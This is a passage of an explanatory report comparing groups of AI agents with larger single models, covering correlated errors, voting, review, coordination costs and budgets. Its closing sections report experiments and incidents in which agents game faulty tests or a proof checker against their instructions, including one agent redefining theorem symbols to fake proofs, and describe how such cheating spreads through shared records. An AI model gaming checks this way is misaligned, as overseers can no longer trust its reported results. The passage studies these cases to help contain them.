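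effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

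This formula is easy to misapply to repeated attempts by one model. Bay and Yearick found that such attempts are almost independent on any given problem, and that the correlation across a benchmark mostly reflects how much its problems differ in difficulty. Voting over repeated attempts is limited by the problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

Average correlation also doesn't show how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this rate β. A system that returns one of its members' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time, however it chooses. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a mathematics benchmark, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though this result rests on only 17 problems.

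A group of models usually scores well below what it would if the best answer were always picked from the group. On Chen's mixed benchmark, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Of four programs that tried to make that choice, the best gained only 9% of the difference between those scores, and two did worse than using the best model every time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows a similar loss from voting. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

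Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups with equally capable ones and found that the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, they gave 0.9 fewer wrong answers per hundred. Another easy improvement is to replace the simple majority rule when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no decisions. They adjusted how many votes an approval needed, which reduced the expected loss by about 16%.

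### Review by another model

Review uses a second model as the verifier, so shared errors matter here too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the mathematics for two models that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability:

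e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose one model reviews another's work, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both, so the reviewer catches 90% of the first model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% get past both and the reviewer catches only 63%. A reviewer with half the error rate and the same correlation would catch 75%.

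Accuracy seems to be a better criterion for choosing a reviewer than the usual one, which is that it come from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. The correlation may well be higher in real reviews, because a reviewer that reads another model's reasoning can be persuaded by it, whereas these models judged fixed claims separately.

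A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, they share at least one mistake. This test misses any pair of models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

### Dependent steps

In a long task, each step often builds on the one before, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability r, then n steps in a row succeed with probability r^n. A model that is 95% reliable per step completes 20 steps 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable does so 82% of the time.

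*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to calculate the length of task a model can complete half the time. If the model gets each step right with probability r, that length is ln 0.5 / ln r, which is 14 steps at 95% and 69 steps at 99%. A four-point gain in single-step accuracy, which would look minor on a benchmark, makes the feasible task about five times as long.

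Splitting the steps among copies of the 95% model still gives the chain a 36% chance of success. Ten attempts at the whole chain would succeed 99% of the time if a verifier could recognise a correct final result. Without such a verifier, the better single model is more reliable unless the group can catch mistakes along the way.

Voting at every step is one way to catch mistakes. Three independent votes raise the reliability of a step from 95% to 99.3%, and the chain succeeds 86% of the time, slightly more often than the better model alone. But if all three copies share half of their mistakes, the chain succeeds only 58% of the time.

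Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took step-by-step voting much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs and just over a million moves. A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed each move, and the system kept asking until one move led every other by m votes. If a call is right with probability r and all errors agree on one alternative, the step succeeds with probability:

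1 / (1 + ((1 − r) / r)^m)

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of model calls grows slightly faster than the length of the task. With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. It also threw away overlong or badly formatted answers, which were more likely to contain mistakes shared by several calls.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every call received the winning strategy, needed only the current position and the last move, and gave an answer that the system could compare exactly with the others. Errors were also nearly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. Few software projects or research problems can be divided into steps like these.

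Sinha and colleagues got a much weaker result from voting. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, which requires no planning, and larger models lasted much longer than small ones. Voting at each turn improved a 12-billion-parameter model only marginally. One likely reason is that the model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's history, it made more mistakes later, unless it had reasoning training. Real chains therefore need not follow r^n. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats that formula as a useful starting point, and describes runs that tend to either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons nobody can yet predict reliably.

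### Dividing work and the cost of communication

When parts of a task don't depend on one another, a group can work on them at the same time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up for n workers if a share f of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 80% of a job can run in parallel, ten models finish it 3.6 times as fast as one. Adding more models can never make the job more than five times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

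The law leaves out communication. Suppose each model must also read a report from every other one, and each report takes 1% as long to read as the whole job takes one model. The time, as a share of the original, becomes:

(1 − f) + f / n + 0.01 × (n − 1)

| Models | Speed-up without communication | Speed-up with it | Total compute with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
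| 10 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

The best group size here is about nine. Beyond that, the group gets slower while its total compute keeps rising, because the number of reports to read grows with nearly the square of the group's size. Sending all reports through one coordinator reduces the reading, but a mistake by the coordinator then affects the whole group.

Dividing a job among instances saves time but doesn't make its hardest part easier. If no instance can solve an essential part, adding instances to the other parts won't help. The parts must also all be right. If each of ten parts has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole job will be correct only about 60% of the time, unless someone checks the parts.

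### A checklist of task features

The first two rows usually matter most. A developer can fill them in by running the small model about 20 times on each of a few dozen typical tasks, recording success for each task separately, and checking a sample of the answers the verifier accepts by hand.

| Feature of the task | Favours a group | Favours a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | A test or proof checker rarely accepts wrong ones | Only another model's opinion is available |
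| Small model's success rate | Low but above zero on nearly every problem | Zero on many problems |
| Small model's most common answer | Usually right | Often wrong |
| Errors of the available models | On different questions | On the same questions |
| Dependent steps | Few, or easy to check one at a time | Many, with no check until the end |
| Division into parts | Large parts that need little discussion | Parts that keep affecting one another |
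| Cost of a wrong answer | Low, or someone will catch it later | High, with an unreliable verifier |

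## Choosing between a larger model and a group

Comparisons between groups and single models often give the group more computation, which may be the only reason it wins. When both use the same amount, the group's advantage shrinks and remains mainly on tasks that can be split into separate parts.

### What survives an equal budget

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early commercial group from 2025. A lead agent (a model that uses tools such as web search in a loop) plans the work and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel. Each has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The group found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing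 up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them.

The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its groups use about 15 times as many, so a group uses roughly 3.75 times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A large part of the 90% gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. Upgrading the model from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, however, helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

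Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four group designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The groups had up to four agents, and every design had the same limit on its total number of reasoning rounds. The table shows the relative difference between the single agent's score and the scores of the best and worst group designs.

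| Task | Single agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, groups scored 0.3% lower than single agents. Financial analysis suited groups because separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations, and a coordinator could combine the results. In the Minecraft task, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which everyone could already see) to a second and the crafting to a third, then used up its budget on messages.

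Groups tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is only a rough guide, since it depends on an estimated effect of group size that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Two of the six kinds of task also don't fit it. The best groups helped on the office tasks even though a single agent already scored high, and groups barely helped on the command-line tasks even though a single agent scored low. The fitted model picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held out of the fit but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well that design will do.

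In this study, agents that worked without communicating had an "error amplification" of 17.2. This figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures create, not the increase in wrong answers. The groups' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five group designs, including debate and a planner with a chain of workers, on questions that require combining several facts. Each had the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average and the best group design 38.0%. Groups did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Equal budgets can still favour the group, because the single agent used fewer tokens than it was allowed. With Google's Gemini models,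 one long call tended to stop well short of the budget, while several short calls together used more of it.

Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a group write from C. Processing C can't add information about Y, so:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one variable gives about another. The best possible reader of C therefore makes no more mistakes than the best possible reader of M. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela accept that a group can catch up when a single agent loses track of what it has read. The argument also assumes that C contains everything the group sees. In a wide search, the sub-agents can read far more pages than would fit in one context window, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of task on which Anthropic's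 group did best.

### Models trained to direct a group

Most of these groups relied on written instructions to coordinate their members. The Chinese developer Moonshot instead trained a model to coordinate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes using reinforcement learning to teach a coordinator when to create sub-agents and which tasks to give them. The sub-agents' parameters stay fixed because a wrong final answer doesn't show which member was at fault.

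Moonshot rewards the coordinator for the quality of the result and, early in training, adds two bonuses. One is for creating sub-agents, because otherwise the coordinator tends to do everything itself. The other is for completed subtasks, because the coordinator can earn the first bonus by starting many pointless sub-agents. Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero.

The swarm, as Moonshot calls the group, scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for the single agent. But the single agent reached 74.9% when it discarded its history each time its context filled up. A single agent could therefore achieve most of the 17.8-point gain, and coordination added the remaining 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

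These comparisons do not hold total tokens equal. Moonshot limits critical steps, which it counts by adding the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage:

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the coordinator takes one step and ten sub-agents take 20 each in parallel, the total is 201 steps but only 21 are critical. The number of critical steps is a good measure of waiting time but not of total compute.

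Running more sub-agents at once doesn't always shorten the wait. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents in parallel on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Sub-agents lose time waiting for one another and repeating work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total tokens kept rising as groups grew, so a developer who wants the cheapest group should compare total tokens and check the quality of the result.

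### Very large groups

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool. The search used about 20,000 agent-hours, work that would have taken one agent running nonstop more than two years. A database search is easy to split into parts, so a group should do well at it.

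The result is less clear evidence of what groups can discover. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If people chose where to look, the agents contributed speed more than insight. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times (September 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

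There will be enough chips to run many groups of this size. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models, or almost 2 billion using cheap ones. With frontier models, that is enough for 32,000 to 180,000 groups of 950. These are upper limits on supply, and it is unclear whether customers would pay for so many agents.

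### How long a coordination gain lasts

Building elaborate coordination is risky while models are improving quickly. The K2.5 swarm's 78.4% on BrowseComp was a very good score in February 2026. According to the *Kimi K2.6* model card, the next version scored 83.2% as a single agent. In July, Kimi announced K3, which scored 90.4% without using a swarm or discarding any history. This larger model removed much of the problem that the swarm was built to solve. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for K2.5, and its context window is about four times as long.

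However, a newer model can also direct a group. The K2.6 swarm scored 86.3%, 3.1 points above the single agent, so the gain from coordination had hardly changed. Moonshot has also extended the method to as many as 300 sub-agents, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. A developer that changes models can therefore keep some of its investment in coordination, but it loses the advantage of an old group over a new single agent.

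Prices give an estimate of how long that advantage lasts. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a group costs 3.75 times as much as one agent, the time until its performance costs no more than the single agent does today is:

ln 3.75 / ln 13 = 0.52 years

That is about six months. By the earlier estimate, single models would keep improving at about two thirds of the recent rate if pretraining compute were capped, and at about 40% of it if all training compute stopped growing. If prices fell more slowly in the same proportion, the six months would become nine months in the first case and 15 in the second. AI-assisted research could shorten all of these periods.

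### Why the kind of limit matters

A group doesn't need a larger training run, but it needs a lot of inference compute. Shortages of power, chips or money therefore restrict groups as well as larger models. The other limits apply mainly to training.

| What stops training runs growing | Effect on a larger model | Effect on groups | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or chips | No capacity for a larger run | Fewer agents, at higher prices | Single agents, with groups for the most valuable tasks |
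| Money | Nobody will pay for the system | Each task has to cover its own cost | Groups only where they earn more than they cost |
| Training data | Larger runs bring smaller gains | Almost none | Groups, if a verifier can check the work |
| Length of a run | More compute requires more chips at once | None | Groups |
| Data exchange between chips | Very large runs waste chip time | Almost none | Groups |
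| An agreed cap on pretraining | The agreement forbids it | None, unless it also limits inference | Groups and more post-training |

Groups can work over slow connections because their members exchange text. A 10,000-token report is about 45 kilobytes, while Epoch AI's example of training across several sites needed a link carrying 6 petabits per second.

If the limit is power, chips or money, a developer also has to decide whether to use its computing power for training or for groups. Training is a cost it pays once, while a group costs more on every task. Suppose a model of GPT-6 Astra's training compute has 1.2 trillion active parameters, which is what 120 training tokens per parameter would give. One agent that writes 100,000 tokens uses about 2.4e17 FLOP. A group uses 3.75 times as much. A model one threefold generation larger has 1.7 times the parameters and uses 1.7 times as much,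 but takes 3e27 FLOP to train. If it does as well as the group, the number of tasks at which it becomes the cheaper option is:

3e27 / ((3.75 − 1.73) × 2.4e17) ≈ 6 billion

Below that number, the group takes less computation. Chips run at lower utilisation when they generate text, so the larger model would start to save chip time sooner. Groups therefore seem better suited to rare and valuable tasks, and larger models to work that millions of customers need every day.

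The forecast for early 2030 was that power, chips and money would all become scarce at about the same size of training run. If one of those shortages ends the growth, groups of models will be a more limited substitute for a larger model than they would be under a cap.

### A budget before and after the endpoint

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks a month, and each success is worth $20. One agent succeeds 60% of the time and costs $1 per task, which buys about 67,000 output tokens at Kimi K3's price of $15 per million. A group succeeds 80% of the time and costs $3.75 per task.

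The group succeeds on an extra 20% of tasks, and each success is worth $20, so the extra successes are worth $4.00 per task. Its extra tokens cost $2.75 per task, which leaves a gain of $1.25 per task, or $12,500 a month. At that rate, it takes eight months to earn back the $100,000 spent on building and testing the coordination software. The gain ends when a single agent can match the group for $1.

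| Situation | Months until one agent matches the group | Group's monthly gain | Result after the cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs keep growing | 6 | $12,500 | −$25,000 |
| A cap on pretraining compute | 9 | $12,500 | +$12,500 |
| All training compute stops growing, same token price | 15 | $12,500 | +$87,500 |
| The same, but a shortage raises the token price by 50% | 15 | −$1,250 | −$118,750 |

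While training runs keep growing, the company should use the single agent and wait for the next model. Under a cap, the group just about breaks even, and it becomes clearly worthwhile if the stop lasts longer. In a shortage, the company should not build the group, because the extra successes cost more than they are worth once token prices rise by more than 45%.

The answer depends on how much a success is worth. At $40, the group would gain $5.25 per task and pay for itself in two months, so it would be worth building in all four situations. If the developer had already trained the model to coordinate, so that the software took no special effort to build, the company could use the group whenever the extra successes covered the cost of the extra tokens. The calculation leaves out the costs of wrong answers and of supervising the group, which can easily outweigh a gain of $1.25.

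### Coordination failures and supervision

Lead agents in Anthropic's early groups started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and sub-agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist or distracted one another with updates. When a lead agent gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced these failures by telling the lead agent how much effort each kind of question needed and by requiring a clear objective and boundaries for each subtask.

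Some problems came from the design. The lead agent waited for every sub-agent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole group, and the lead agent could not redirect sub-agents while they worked. Letting agents work without waiting would save time but make it harder to keep their information consistent. Small changes to the lead agent could also affect the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably, so testing each agent separately is not enough.

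A group of agents gives supervisors more to read and more ways to miss the cause of a failure. Anthropic could not explain why some groups missed obvious information until it recorded every step. At the scale of the DNA search, a person who spent one minute on each agent-hour would need over 300 hours to review the record. Another model can do most of the reading, but it may miss the same things the agents do.

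### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour that would stay isolated in a single agent can also spread through a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

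Only 7% of agents working alone cheated in this way. At that rate, a team of 16 would have a 69% chance of containing at least one cheater (1 − 0.93^16), even if agents never influenced one another. A shared record of earlier work can then spread the cheating. In teams with such a record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

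Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. No work in these networks was labelled as accepted, so seeing the code was enough for cheating to spread.

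Agents sometimes copied cheats even when a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing cheats in the record, almost always marked as rejected. One likely reason is that the record showed agents a method that passed the test when honest code could not. Agents copied cheats much more often when the cheats were labeled as accepted, apparently because they treated the label as permission.

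Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. But when a warning came after the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated.

These rates may not apply to every group. Every task had a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the network experiments used only one OpenAI model. On the second problem in the network experiments, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, although another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer should therefore test the exact model and task it plans to use, and let the model see other agents' work during the test.

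The same problem occurred in a group of research agents at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a gap in the program checking its mathematical proofs. The agent could make an unproven statement trivially true by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group had solved 37 problems honestly, and then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheating.

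It is harder to measure how strongly such behaviour spreads outside controlled experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged their cheating more than caused it. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

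The experiments also suggest that limiting what passes from one task to the next can contain a cheat. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new instance for each task loses some useful context, but it is inexpensive and removes most of the carry-over. It would not have helped at DeepMind unless someone had also removed the false proofs from the library and repaired the checker.
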